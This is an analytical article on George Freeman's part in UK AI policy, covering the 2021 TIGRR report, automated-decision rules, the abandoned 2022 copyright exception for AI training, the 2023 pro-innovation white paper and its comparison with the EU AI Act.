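# George Freeman on the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation

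## From biotech investor to the 2021 taskforce on regulation

George Freeman is a British Conservative politician who has been the member of Parliament (MP) for Mid Norfolk since 2010. He was the UK's science minister from September 2021 to July 2022 and again from October 2022 to November 2023, while the government was working out a general policy on regulating artificial intelligence. The policy, which the government called "pro-innovation", left AI to the existing regulators of medicines, finance and other fields. Other ministers led the policy, but Freeman's views matter because he had put his name to a 2021 report to the prime minister that contained much of the same thinking, and because he was a minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when it published the policy in 2023.

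A secretary of state heads a British government department and normally sits in the cabinet. A minister of state works under the secretary of state and handles part of the department's business, and a parliamentary under-secretary of state ranks one step lower. Freeman was never a secretary of state. He had been a minister of state at the Department for Transport before his first term as science minister, when UK Parliament listed him as a parliamentary under-secretary at a committee hearing where he gave evidence. He became a minister of state again when he returned as science minister in October 2022. A white paper sets out government proposals, often before the government brings a bill to Parliament, so the AI white paper of March 2023 did not itself change the law.

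Freeman spent fifteen years in biomedical venture capital, funding young companies, before he entered politics. According to BioPharma-Reporter's *UK life sciences minister* (2014), he joined the investment fund Merlin Biosciences in 1997, led Amedis Pharma until Takeda bought it in 2004, and then worked at 4D, a firm that matched projects from universities, drug companies and hospitals. Investors in such small companies encounter regulation mostly as a cost that comes before any revenue. Concern about small firms recurs throughout the report he later signed.

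In 2014 David Cameron made Freeman minister for life sciences, a post he held until 2016. Freeman told the Institute for Government that he was the first person to hold it, and that four ministers later shared the work Cameron had combined in one job. He was a transport minister from July 2019 to February 2020, and left government for good in 2023. In 2025 the *About George* page on his website listed him as deputy chair of the Commons science and technology committee and trade envoy to four countries in South-East Asia.

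### The taskforce and its framework

In February 2021, with the UK newly outside the EU's rules, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked three Conservative MPs to look for regulations worth changing. Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, chaired the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform (2021), or TIGRR, and the other members were Theresa Villiers, a former environment secretary, and Freeman. The government published the taskforce's report on 16 June 2021. It contains around 100 recommendations, on subjects including offshore wind and probiotic foods. Five pages cover data protection, and roughly the last two of those deal with AI. Panopticon's *TIGRR Warning* (2021), a legal blog commentary, predicted little argument over many of the recommendations, since hardly anyone objects to rules that are "simple" and "adaptable".

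The MPs began by contrasting two legal traditions. In a common law system, such as England's, judges develop much of the law case by case, and later courts follow earlier rulings. In the code-based systems of continental Europe, legislators try to write the rules out in full beforehand. TIGRR blamed forty years of EU influence for pulling British regulation towards codes, which the MPs thought inflexible and slow to amend. They wanted Parliament to set the limits and regulators to write simpler rules within them, with court decisions filling in the detail. They wanted data law to work the same way, so that judges could adapt it to AI and blockchain.

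Relying on case law has a drawback that the MPs only partly acknowledged. Until somebody goes to court, a company building something new has little more than a broad principle to go on. The MPs granted that their approach would need checks and balances to keep the law predictable, but most of those they described concern oversight by Parliament, which does not give companies the missing guidance.

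The MPs put what they called the Proportionality Principle at the centre of the framework. They argued that the EU had applied its "precautionary principle" (roughly, that regulators may restrict something before anyone has proved it harmful) more cautiously than the risks justified. They wanted rules to match both the size of the risk and the organisation's capacity to follow them. A community group should not face the same requirements as one of the largest companies on the London stock market. The penalty for a harmful data breach should reflect the harm done and the firm's size and ability to pay. For a farm or a food company, considering risk and considering capacity will usually lead to the same rules. With software the two can conflict, because a company of ten people can run a model that makes decisions about a million, and the principle as the MPs stated it does not settle which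 should take priority.

The MPs also wanted regulators to set technology-neutral goals, "regulating the end product, not the process", and let firms decide how to meet them. Their example was Japanese health and safety regulation, which looks at how well a company's systems detect and reduce risks and gives the company more freedom over design.

TIGRR recommended sandboxes for cases where nobody yet knows what a sensible rule would be. A sandbox is a trial in which a regulator lifts some obligations so that firms can test a new product. The regulator can also use it to find out whether those obligations were needed. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, opened the first sandbox for financial technology in June 2016. The MPs wanted many more sandboxes around the country, along with "scaleboxes" to give growing companies extra help from their supervisors.

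All of this relies heavily on regulators, and TIGRR wanted to give them more power to change detailed rules without waiting for an Act of Parliament, as well as legal objectives to promote competition and innovation. This was partly because there was too much legislation for Parliament to revise line by line. The Bank of England and its regulatory arm had recently gone through more than 10,000 pages of EU financial legislation. The MPs also thought that a regulator whose only incentive is to avoid risk will fall back on "better safe than sorry". They wanted the new objectives to apply to several bodies, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law.

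As a counterweight, the taskforce proposed a much stronger Regulatory Reform Committee in the House of Commons, with a remit across government and expert support modelled on the National Audit Office, which examines public spending. Lord Frost (2021), a Cabinet Office minister, replied for the government that September. He pointed to a consultation on the whole framework but did not mention the committee.

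### What the MPs proposed for AI

The AI passage, paragraphs 217 to 227, is in a chapter on replacing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that the UK had kept in a domestic version. The MPs left the wider framework for AI to a government strategy that was still being prepared, and dealt mainly with how data law affected AI.

Their first complaint was about the data used to train machine learning systems, which learn from large numbers of examples. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and to limit it to what those purposes need. TIGRR argued that this stops AI developers from collecting data before they understand its value and from reusing old data for new purposes. The MPs overstated the rule, since the GDPR bars only reuse that is incompatible with the original purpose. Even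 so, developers have to be able to show that a new use is compatible, which is hard to plan for when nobody has thought of that use yet.

TIGRR's bolder proposal was to remove Article 22, which let people refuse to have a computer alone make a decision about them if the outcome affected their legal position or mattered to them about as much. The MPs objected to the cost of the article for firms that automated a routine process, which had to keep a manual one running for people who opted out. Under the proposal, an organisation would instead have to show that its automated profiling met a "legitimate or public interest test", and the ICO would write guidance on how to apply that test and on fairness, accountability and transparency. If ministers found this too radical, the MPs suggested permitting automated decisions, ending the required human review, and asking organisations only for basic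 explanations of how their systems make decisions.

In the same passage, however, the MPs proposed regulating AI in healthcare as a medical device. This would bring it under the safety rules of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which involve more supervision than ordinary software gets. The MPs cited a study in which a machine learning system detected skin cancer from images more reliably than dermatologists. In his reply, Frost promised new MHRA rules for devices that use software and AI.

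### A refused loan

Suppose someone applies for a loan on a website and a scoring model rejects the application within seconds, without any employee looking at it. The refusal is serious enough for these rules to apply. The regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example.

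Under Article 22 as it stood in 2021, the lender could make a solely automated decision only if it was necessary for a contract, authorised by domestic law, or based on the applicant's explicit consent, according to ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*. The lender also had to tell applicants about the processing and give them a simple way to ask for human intervention or challenge the result. Applicants could therefore insist that a person at the lender review the decision, but not that they approve the application.

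TIGRR's main proposal would have removed that demand. The lender would have had to show a legitimate interest, presumably in making quick and cheap credit decisions, and to give proper consideration to the applicant's interests. The applicant could still have complained to the ICO that the lender had failed this test or treated people unfairly, but the complaint would have been about the lender's system and a slow way to get one loan reconsidered. The applicant would have gained in one respect, because the MPs did not want lenders to rely on consent alone, which people often give without understanding what they are agreeing to. The fallback proposal would have given the applicant a basic explanation but, again, nobody to appeal to.

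Ministers began consulting on the removal of Article 22 in September 2021, The Independent reported. In his letter that month, Frost praised the taskforce's work on data but did not name the article. By 2023 a government bill before Parliament would have narrowed the article's protection, and Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked parliamentarians to preserve it in its submission *JCHR Evidence Data Protection Bill* (2023). A change became law two years later, under a Labour government.

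Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gives the MPs about half of what they wanted. It replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, and has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Most of the Act's other data protection provisions started the same day, according to the government's commencement plan, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, but the plan left a duty to set up complaints procedures until about a year after the Act became law in June 2025. The lender no longer needs one of the three old grounds unless the decision draws on specially protected data, such as health records. However, it may not base an automated refusal on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of pre-approved purposes. The refused applicant is still entitled to have information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO, quoted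 in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, says the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

The MPs' complaint about training data also had some success. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, judges that changes to the purpose rules give organisations much more freedom to reuse personal data for training AI.

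A decision counts as solely automated only if it had no meaningful human involvement, so a lender could avoid the four safeguards by passing off an employee's quick glance as meaningful. The secretary of state can specify by regulation which cases count. The ICO's draft guidance is fairly demanding. It requires the reviewer to have the training to understand the system and the authority to change the result, and to act before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough. The guidance was not yet final in the autumn, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its work on automated decisions as forthcoming.

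### The argument over human review

Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, immediately attacked the taskforce, saying its proposals signalled a "desire to gut GDPR and your privacy rights" (Computing, *Government report on overhauling GDPR alarms privacy campaigners*). The group has held to that position. In *Briefing*, a paper the group prepared for MPs debating the later bill, Mariano delli Santi (2025) objected that the bill still removed important protections, and recommended extending Article 22 to decisions that are only partly automated.

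The three MPs gave a partial answer in their report. Article 22 did not apply once a human had meaningfully reviewed an algorithm's output, but they wrote that the output could still be wrong, biased or impossible to explain. They also argued that the law often ruled out automated decisions that would have been better than a person's. Some of their opponents accept that output can still be flawed after human review. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* describes automation bias, the well-documented habit of trusting computers too much, and warns that officials may rubber-stamp a score. It concludes that the law should require genuine review.

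The MPs' point shows that human review is not enough, but a person who can notice a mistake is still worth a lot to an applicant whose credit file contains somebody else's unpaid debt. TIGRR offered an interest test and some guidance in place of the human check, but these fall short of the taskforce's own standard. If regulation should look at results, the natural replacement is a test of how often the lender's model is wrong, and for whom.

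### Regulating uses, and whose ideas these were

Several of the proposals anticipate the central idea of the 2023 white paper, that government should regulate what people do with AI and not the technology itself. A preference for technology-neutral rules leads fairly directly to that idea. So does treating a diagnostic system as a medical device, because the MHRA would regulate an image-recognition method used in a clinic, while quite different rules would apply to the same method in a warehouse. In its energy chapter, TIGRR applied the same idea to electricity suppliers, wanting rules to depend on what a business does and not on what type of firm it is. The Article 22 proposal fits this idea less well, because the same new interest test would have covered loans, job applications and benefit claims.

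It is hard to say how much of this was Freeman's own. Three people signed the report, civil servants helped to compile it, and the MPs presented its views as jointly theirs. The chapters on clinical trials and digital health are closest to his career, so he may have shaped them most, but that is only a guess. There is firmer evidence for his views on regulating by use, because he later told PoliticsHome, in *George Freeman interview*, that AI was "a suite of technologies" and that the UK wanted to "regulate the application". There is little evidence of his own view on Article 22 beyond the joint signature. Frost sent the government's reply to the taskforce on 16 September 2021, and Freeman became science minister the next day.

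## Science minister: a new department and a retreat on AI and copyright

Freeman first served as science minister in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), which then ran science policy. Soon after his appointment, he told MPs he had come to implement the prime minister's vision of "a science superpower and an innovation nation". He kept using both phrases for the next two years, and his case for regulating AI early and lightly developed from them.

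### "Science superpower" and "innovation nation"

Freeman explained the phrases "science superpower" and "innovation nation" to peers in March 2022, in a session published as the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Delivering a UK science and technology strategy* (2022). "Science superpower" referred to the country's standing abroad, while "innovation nation" referred to the economy at home and the long-standing complaint that companies elsewhere make the money from British researchers' discoveries. He said he had deliberately borrowed the name from a 1990s Labour Party paper to show that the project was not partisan.

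Money connected the two. The government's research budget was rising from £15 billion a year to £22 billion, but by Freeman's figures China was spending £240 billion and the United States £180 billion. Britain could not match that from taxes, so industry would have to pay for much of the growth, and it would come only if the country was a good place to develop and sell things. Freeman said in a Cambridge lecture the following month that a country cannot be a science superpower without being an innovation nation (written up in Francis and Foster, 2022, *What do we mean by a Science Superpower?*).

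Freeman told the peers that Britain should use its freedom from EU rules for a "race to the top". He argued that if the government wrote clear rules for a new kind of product years before the EU did, investors and customers would trust the product sooner, and companies would come to Britain to develop it. His examples were driverless vehicles, gene editing, satellite launches and foods with added health benefits. By February 2023 he had added AI to these examples.

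He gave a longer version on 11 January 2023 at Onward, a centre-right think tank. The immediate subject was Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that the UK was still waiting to join. Freeman hoped a British alternative might get Brussels to "pick up the phone", according to *UK Horizon alternative ‘aims to make Brussels pick up the phone’* (Times Higher Education, 2023). But most of the speech was about growth. *‘Science Superpower’* (d’Angelo, 2023), a summary for the Campaign for Science and Engineering, highlighted regional clusters of research companies, pension reforms to bring in long-term investment, and the use of regulation and government purchasing to make the UK a "test bed" for emerging industries.

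On 8 March 2023, in a Commons debate on genomics and national security, Freeman defined a science superpower in five parts:

1. It does world-class science.
2. It uses that science to solve the world's problems as well as to study them.
3. It is a hub for scientists, whose careers are international.
4. It attracts much more industrial research and development.
5. It stands up for the values science depends on, among them free speech, critical thinking and respect for intellectual property and the law.

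He had been giving lists like this for a year, and the last item had changed most, from "geopolitical soft power" in March 2022 to values by 2023. The values item had a strong element of security because he was thinking of states that steal research. None of the five items concerns rules for new products, which belonged to the innovation nation.

Lord Krebs recalled in the *Science and Technology Superpower (Science and Technology Committee Report) Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2023) that some witnesses to a Lords inquiry believed Britain was already a science superpower, while others called the phrase a "meaningless slogan". Jones, in *Science Superpower*, a response to the Onward speech, welcomed the attention to places outside the south-east but pointed out that high-tech industries had contributed most to Britain's productivity slowdown. Productivity in pharmaceuticals grew by 0.6% a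 year from 1998 to 2008, then fell by 0.2% a year from 2009 to 2019. Freeman had told the peers that the country would escape its debts through science-based sectors growing at 50% or 100% a year. Some companies do grow that fast, but the pharmaceutical figures suggest that being good at a science doesn't guarantee growth in the industry built on it.

At a Conservative conference event covered in Times Higher Education's *Freeman* (2023), Freeman later claimed to have coined "science superpower" himself. The definitions are his, but his claim to the phrase is hard to reconcile with his calling it the prime minister's vision in 2021, unless he had supplied the phrase before he took office.

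### A new department, and who held the AI brief

On 7 February 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak broke up BEIS and created DSIT, with Michelle Donelan as secretary of state. Freeman moved from BEIS to DSIT as a minister under her. On 6 March Donelan published the Science and Technology Framework, a plan for making the UK a "science and technology superpower" by 2030.

In *Science and Technology Update*, Donelan listed the plan's ten points for Parliament: identify critical technologies, signal the UK's strengths, invest in research, build up skills, finance innovative companies, use government procurement to drive innovation, work internationally, improve access to infrastructure, regulate in an innovative way while influencing global standards, and make the public sector more innovative. To identify the critical technologies, officials had assessed more than 50 against eight criteria, including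 market potential and national security, and chosen five: AI, engineering biology, future telecommunications, semiconductors and quantum technologies. Donelan announced £250 million for projects in AI, quantum and engineering biology, and £117 million for doctoral training in AI.

The ninth point of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The UK Science and Technology Framework (March 2023)* (2023) is regulation. Ministers promised that by 2030 every critical technology would have regulators with clear roles, including where a technology crosses the boundaries between them. They also wanted to have "moved fast relative to others" in making rules, to gain a first-mover advantage. This is very close to Freeman's idea of a test bed. The details for AI were to come in the white paper, published later that month. Wanting rules early is in some tension with wanting few of them,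 but ministers promised "rules" in general and formal regulations only "where appropriate", so a technical standard or a regulator's guidance might be enough.

The record does not show how much of this was Freeman's work. Donelan signed the framework's foreword and presented it to the Commons, and her written statement on the framework and the department's creation does not mention him. Freeman did speak for both. He answered a written question on the superpower aims on the day the framework was published (Freeman, 2023, *Science*). Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023) records him telling MPs in May that turning research into business was a key part of the framework. He also sat on the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet committee that was to oversee delivery, and may well have influenced the text from there. But the government had made science a strategic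 priority in its 2021 review of security and foreign policy, before he became science minister, so the similarity between his speeches and the framework is weak evidence that he wrote it.

Before DSIT existed, ministers in different departments shared responsibility for AI. On 1 February 2023 Freeman told MPs that his job covered AI policy, including the government's Office for AI, and the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), which handles patents and copyright. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) also had a share. In 2022 he had told the peers about working with Chris Philp, a DCMS minister, to get other departments to use AI, and he later wrote of a "fellow minister for AI" there. Under DSIT the brief passed to Viscount Camrose, a junior minister in the House of Lords. Freeman therefore held all or half of the AI brief for only the first few months of his second term,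 and the most important thing he did with it concerned copyright.

### The 2022 copyright exception

Developers train an AI model on enormous numbers of texts, images or recordings, which they normally have to copy. Copyright lets the owner of a work forbid copying, subject to exceptions set by Parliament. One exception covers text and data mining, in which software copies and analyses works to find patterns, but it applies only to non-commercial research, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014). A company building a product therefore generally needs a licence.

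On 28 June 2022 the IPO announced a plan to extend the exception to cover mining for any purpose, including commercial ones. Owners could still have charged for access to their work, for example through a paywall, but they could not have opted out. A photographer who displayed pictures on an open website would have had no right to stop a company from copying them to train an image generator, and no right to a fee.

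Freeman set out the IPO's reasoning in the debate of 1 February 2023. The EU, the United States, Japan and Singapore all had wider copyright exceptions than the UK, and some of those consulted thought British law was driving away investment in AI. Researchers in the life and social sciences complained as well as technology companies. They could negotiate fairly easily with a university or another obvious owner, but they often could not find out whom to ask about material from the internet, and one project might involve many owners. Freeman thought this was a real problem and said the IPO had been "asking the right questions".

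Musicians, writers and publishers objected to losing control and income. Damian Collins, a Conservative former chair of the Commons culture committee, answered comparisons with other countries by saying that none had an exception as wide as the one proposed, and that Singapore, which came closest, was not a net exporter of music. Freeman agreed that the rules had to suit the economy they applied to. He also distinguished between creators who never want a machine to use their work and those who would allow it for a fair price. The first group needs a way to opt out, and the second needs a way to negotiate, which is difficult for individuals without a large organisation behind them.

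He had some personal ties to both sides. He told MPs that he had once run a very basic AI business that searched failed medicines for ones that might suit particular patients. By current standards, he said, it was "an algorithm with an elastic band connected to it". His wife was a musician, artist and writer, and his brother worked in film.

Freeman announced that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals", but this was not yet formal policy. When John Spellar, a Labour MP, asked twice whether it was, Freeman replied that he and Julia Lopez, the DCMS minister, had written to colleagues to stop the plan but that the government's committees still had to agree. He confirmed to Collins that existing law would stand in the meantime. He wanted to "draw breath" and consult again with better data on how creators were earning money.

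### Freeman's two accounts of 2022

In the same speech Freeman said that the proposals "were published after I left Government", and concluded that ministers should not legislate in times of political turmoil. But he was still the minister for intellectual property when the IPO published them. Managing IP's *UK IP minister moves on but questions remain over AI comments* pointed out that he resigned from Boris Johnson's government nine days later, on 7 July 2022. The magazine asked his office and BEIS to explain but had received no reply by 7 February.

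Freeman (2025) gave a different account two years later in *We can harness AI without sacrificing creative industries*, an article for The Times. He wrote that the AI industry had lobbied him in 2022 to "wave through" freedoms for text and data mining, and that he had "refused". He said that he and his counterpart at DCMS had felt the industry was not taking artists' concerns seriously, and had told it to come back with protections and a fair way of paying artists.

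Whether the two accounts are compatible depends on when in 2022 Freeman refused. If he refused before July, the agency he was responsible for went on to publish much the same plan, and it is odd that he did not mention his refusal in 2023, when it would have been an excellent defence. If he refused after returning in October, the accounts fit, because he told MPs that he and Lopez had met promptly on his return to deal with the matter. The later date seems likelier. Even so, "I refused" omits that the plan first appeared while he was the minister, and he did not explain on either occasion who had approved it. He is also more critical of the AI companies in the article than in the 2023 speech, where he defended the plan as "in the spirit" of other countries' laws and worried about driving AI investors away.

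The article's broader argument was that giving AI companies "carte blanche" was bad business as well as unfair. Britain already earns money from setting standards and settling disputes, and Freeman thought that becoming a world centre for AI rules might be worth more to the country than having the AI companies based there, though he offered no figures. The comparison with legal services is of limited help, because foreign companies choose English law when it suits them, and an AI developer has no similar reason to choose a country where it must pay for training data, though it might if the alternative were years of lawsuits. This suggests that clear rules have some commercial value, but it is far from enough to show that they are worth more than an AI industry.

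Regulating AI companies and hosting them are also less separate than Freeman's comparison suggests, because a British rule about copying does not reach a company that copies abroad unless Parliament also makes compliance a condition of selling the model in the UK. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped its claim about the training during the trial for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Getty then lost its remaining copyright claim in the High Court in 2025, and in 2026 it asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

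### The law in late 2026

His article appeared just as a Labour consultation on the subject was closing. In December 2024 ministers had proposed letting developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out. This was much closer than the IPO's plan to what Freeman had described in 2023, since it let creators refuse, but it met the same opposition. The European Audiovisual Observatory puts the number of responses to the consultation at 11,520, and most respondents rejected the preferred option, according to the UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*. An opt-out leaves owners to find out who is copying their work and tell them to stop, which is harder for an illustrator working alone than for a record label.

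On 18 March 2026 the technology secretary, Kendall (2026), told Parliament that the government "no longer have a preferred option" and would not legislate yet. She promised a summer consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's face or voice), a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, a review of the tools creators can use to control their work online, and a working group on licensing for small creative businesses.

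The exception for text and data mining still covers only non-commercial research, as it did when Freeman spoke in February 2023. Developers also have no specific legal duty to publish what they train on. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which has more than 10,000 signatures, asked for one, and the government replied in August 2026 that its review would look at best practice. By October the digital replicas consultation was late. In *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to ministers, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, asked when the consultation would start and what had happened to the rest of the programme.

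### The end of the framework and of DSIT

Donelan had called the framework "enduring" and meant it to last until 2030. The government has since withdrawn the March 2023 text and replaced it with a newer version. Andy Burnham then abolished the department in July 2026, on his first day as prime minister. Most of its work on science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Digital government and online safety went to the culture department.

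Freeman was pleased, telling Times Higher Education in *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026) that research needed to be part of the whole economy and of every department's work, "Not just an AI deep-tech department focused on Google". As a member of the Commons science committee, he had often complained that DSIT neglected other technologies in favour of AI. Although he had been one of the department's first ministers, his view was consistent with what he had said before it existed. In March 2022 he told the peers that he relished seeing the science budget share of his department at the time fall from 77% to 71%, because it meant that defence, health and transport had serious research budgets of their own.

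Ben Johnson, a former adviser to several science ministers, took the opposite view in the same article. DSIT had brought the people working on AI research, supply chains and regulation into one department, and Johnson doubted that a single AI minister could coordinate their work across several. Kanishka Narayan remained AI minister, in a post now split between the business department and the Cabinet Office, with the right to attend cabinet. Copyright is an early test of Johnson's concern. The first question in Dinenage's letter, three months after DSIT was broken up, was which minister was now responsible for it.

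## The 2023 AI white paper and the case for regulating uses

On 18 July 2022, eleven days after Freeman resigned from Boris Johnson's government, ministers published a short policy paper on regulating AI. In the accompanying statement, Hansard's *AI* (2022), they promised a full white paper later that year. The white paper came out on 29 March 2023, when Freeman was back in office at DSIT. Michelle Donelan signed the foreword and presented the proposals to Parliament, and Viscount Camrose was the minister responsible for AI. Freeman had told MPs in February that the government was working on a strategy for regulating AI, but little else connects him with the drafting.

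### How the framework would work

Ministers started from a complaint by industry. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), they described the existing law on AI as a "complex patchwork" and accepted that the lack of common rules left companies unsure what applied to them. An AI Act would have been one remedy. They chose instead to give the existing regulators five principles to apply:

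1. Safety, security and robustness: systems should work reliably and resist attack.
2. Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, where it matters, how the system reaches its results.
3. Fairness: systems should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
4. Accountability and governance: somebody identifiable should answer for the system.
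5. Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful result.

Each regulator would decide what the principles required in its own field. Donelan explains why in her foreword. Using a chatbot to summarise a long article carries very different risks from using the same chatbot to give medical advice.

The principles had no legal force at first. In the UK government's 2022 paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, ministers had asked regulators to consider "lighter touch options" such as guidance. By 2023 they expected to introduce a law after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have to consider the principles properly but could still decide that something else mattered more. Ministers would drop the idea if the voluntary version worked. According to a legal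 commentary that June (EU Law Analysis, 2023), the duty was likely to take at least two or three years to introduce.

Ministers also promised a central team, because many of the people they consulted thought the coordination proposed in 2022 was too weak. The team would monitor the framework, assess risks across the economy, look for gaps between regulators and support sandboxes. Looking for gaps was probably its most important job, because a regulator can apply a principle well in its own field and still have no authority over a problem just outside it.

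### Scans, loans and job applications

The UK has no single AI regulator, as the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom* explains, so different regulators are responsible for an AI system that reads hospital scans, one that scores loan applications and one that sorts job applicants.

The MHRA regulates the scan reader. Software that its maker intends for diagnosis is normally a medical device, so the maker must show that it meets safety and performance requirements before selling it. For riskier devices, an independent body checks the evidence. The MHRA can demand information, order the maker to correct a fault or stop supplying the product, and prosecute. In England, the Care Quality Commission also inspects the hospital that uses the software.

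The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees the loan model. A consumer lender needs FCA authorisation and must check that borrowers can afford to repay. Since July 2023, lenders have also had to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers. The FCA can fine a lender, restrict its business or make it pay compensation. The ICO enforces the rules on automated decisions. However, the FCA mostly deals with lenders and has much less power over a software company that sells them a scoring model.

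No single regulator is responsible for hiring. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law and can investigate an employer, require a plan for putting things right and go to court, but it cannot impose fines. The ICO can fine an employer or a software company that misuses applicants' data. An applicant who suspects that a program marked her down for her age can take the employer to an employment tribunal, but she first has to find out that the employer used one.

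The three cases show how much the white paper's approach depends on laws Parliament had already passed. Medical device law applies to the scan reader's designer before the product is used on any patient, but discrimination law is usually enforced only after the hiring program has rejected somebody, and then mainly against the employer. The white paper's five shared principles do little to reduce this difference because they give regulators no new powers.

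### Freeman's argument

Freeman made his own case for the policy in mid-2023, in an interview with The House, a magazine about Parliament. As Church reports in *The George Freeman interview*, he described AI as "a suite of technologies" with "hugely different applications", and wanted to regulate those applications. That description is hard to dispute, since a rule strict enough for the scan reader would be absurd for a program that recommends songs.

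He added that the approach would avoid "demonising a technology, which history has shown is normally a mistake", and would keep attention on everyday concerns about where AI was in use. He gave no historical examples. Some would support him, but governments have also been too slow to restrict things such as asbestos, and it is hard to know in advance which kind of case a new technology will be. His practical argument is better, because a regulator that asks how often an AI tool misses tumours on scans is likely to do more good than one that asks whether AI is dangerous.

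In the copyright debate of February 2023, Freeman had extended his "race to the top" argument, that early and trusted rules attract companies, to AI. He told MPs that rules which "command the confidence of both consumers and investors" would also give Britain a lead in setting standards. He did not expect "a huge dividend" from scrapping all the rules inherited from the EU, although he made fun of one that required coffee machines to turn themselves off after half an hour.

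The argument about confidence is hard to reconcile with the white paper. Investors and patients gain confidence from rules they can rely on, but regulators were free to give the five principles as much or as little weight as they liked. Freeman could reply that the underlying law on medical devices, credit and discrimination was already binding. That reply is good for scans, fairly good for loans and weaker for hiring, where someone worried about unfair software would want to know which regulator would check it.

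Giulia Gentile, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, had a more basic objection. Church quotes her impression that the government was allowing innovation "to triumph as a value in itself" without considering the wider disruption to society. Ministers had listed dangers to health, privacy and human rights, and two of the five principles, fairness and redress, concern the people AI affects. But when ministers explained why risk mattered, they repeatedly argued that people would not adopt AI without trusting it. Safeguards justified this way are vulnerable wherever the public doesn't notice the harm. Similar criticism continued after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government. According to Computer Weekly, Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch criticised Labour's "very optimistic and commercial-focused" outlook before a parliamentary committee in November 2025.

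### Is the EU's approach so different?

Freeman told The House that the EU "has decided that you can regulate for one thing called AI". Donelan presented the white paper in her *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* (Donelan, 2023) and similarly contrasted it with "rigid approaches taken elsewhere" that risked burdening small businesses.

The EU AI Act, still a draft when Freeman spoke, became law in August 2024. He was right that it has a single definition of an AI system, but most of its duties depend on what the system is for. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including some kinds of social scoring. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including sorting job applications and assessing creditworthiness. The scan reader is likely to count as high-risk by another route, because EU medical device law already requires an outside assessment of such products.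 A spam filter has almost no obligations under the Act. The draft already graded uses by risk, so Freeman's description was misleading on the point he cared about most.

The main differences are that the EU put its requirements into law, wrote one list of them for all high-risk uses, and placed many of the duties on the company that develops the system. The UK left each regulator to work out its own requirements. The EU's approach is considerably better for the job applicant, because the maker of the hiring program has to manage its risks before anyone uses it. The final Act clearly departs from regulating by use only in its separate rules for general-purpose models.

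Detailed statutory rules have been slow to take effect. According to the consultancy College Green Group, standalone high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity from December 2027. British regulators, by contrast, were free to act on the five principles in 2023.

Chi Onwurah, then Labour's shadow science minister, had challenged Freeman on who was ahead. In the February debate she said that the United States and the EU had already made strides in regulating AI and that Britain ought to respond. She also asked who chaired the National Science and Technology Council, and Freeman answered only that question. He could have replied that the EU had nothing in force and that American policy consisted largely of voluntary guidance. Her objection has grown stronger since, because British companies that sell AI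 systems in Europe will have to meet the EU's requirements whatever Parliament does, even though Britain published its principles first. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### The claim about jobs

Church also asked Freeman about a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could replace the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. Freeman was not worried. He said history had proven that new technologies create at least as many jobs as they replace, and that people in repetitive and stressful work would move on to something better if there were ways to train them for the new industries.

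This claim has a good record for total employment over several decades. Two centuries of mechanisation have not left most people without work. But particular workers can do badly for years even if the total recovers, and the best recent evidence is about them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of the work AI can do. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The economists allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, so a general slump at technology companies does not easily explain the result.

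The study covers the United States, and a relative fall does not show that AI has reduced the total number of jobs. Freeman's claim could still prove true, but it was a poor answer to the question because a graduate who can't get a first job gains little from the long-run average. The historical argument also assumes that people will be better than machines at most of the new work, which was safer to assume about looms than it is about AI. Labour's technology secretary was more candid in January 2026, saying in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026) that "some jobs will go" and that others would replace them. She also announced a Future of Work Unit to study the effects and organise help for workers.

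### Passwords and baby monitors

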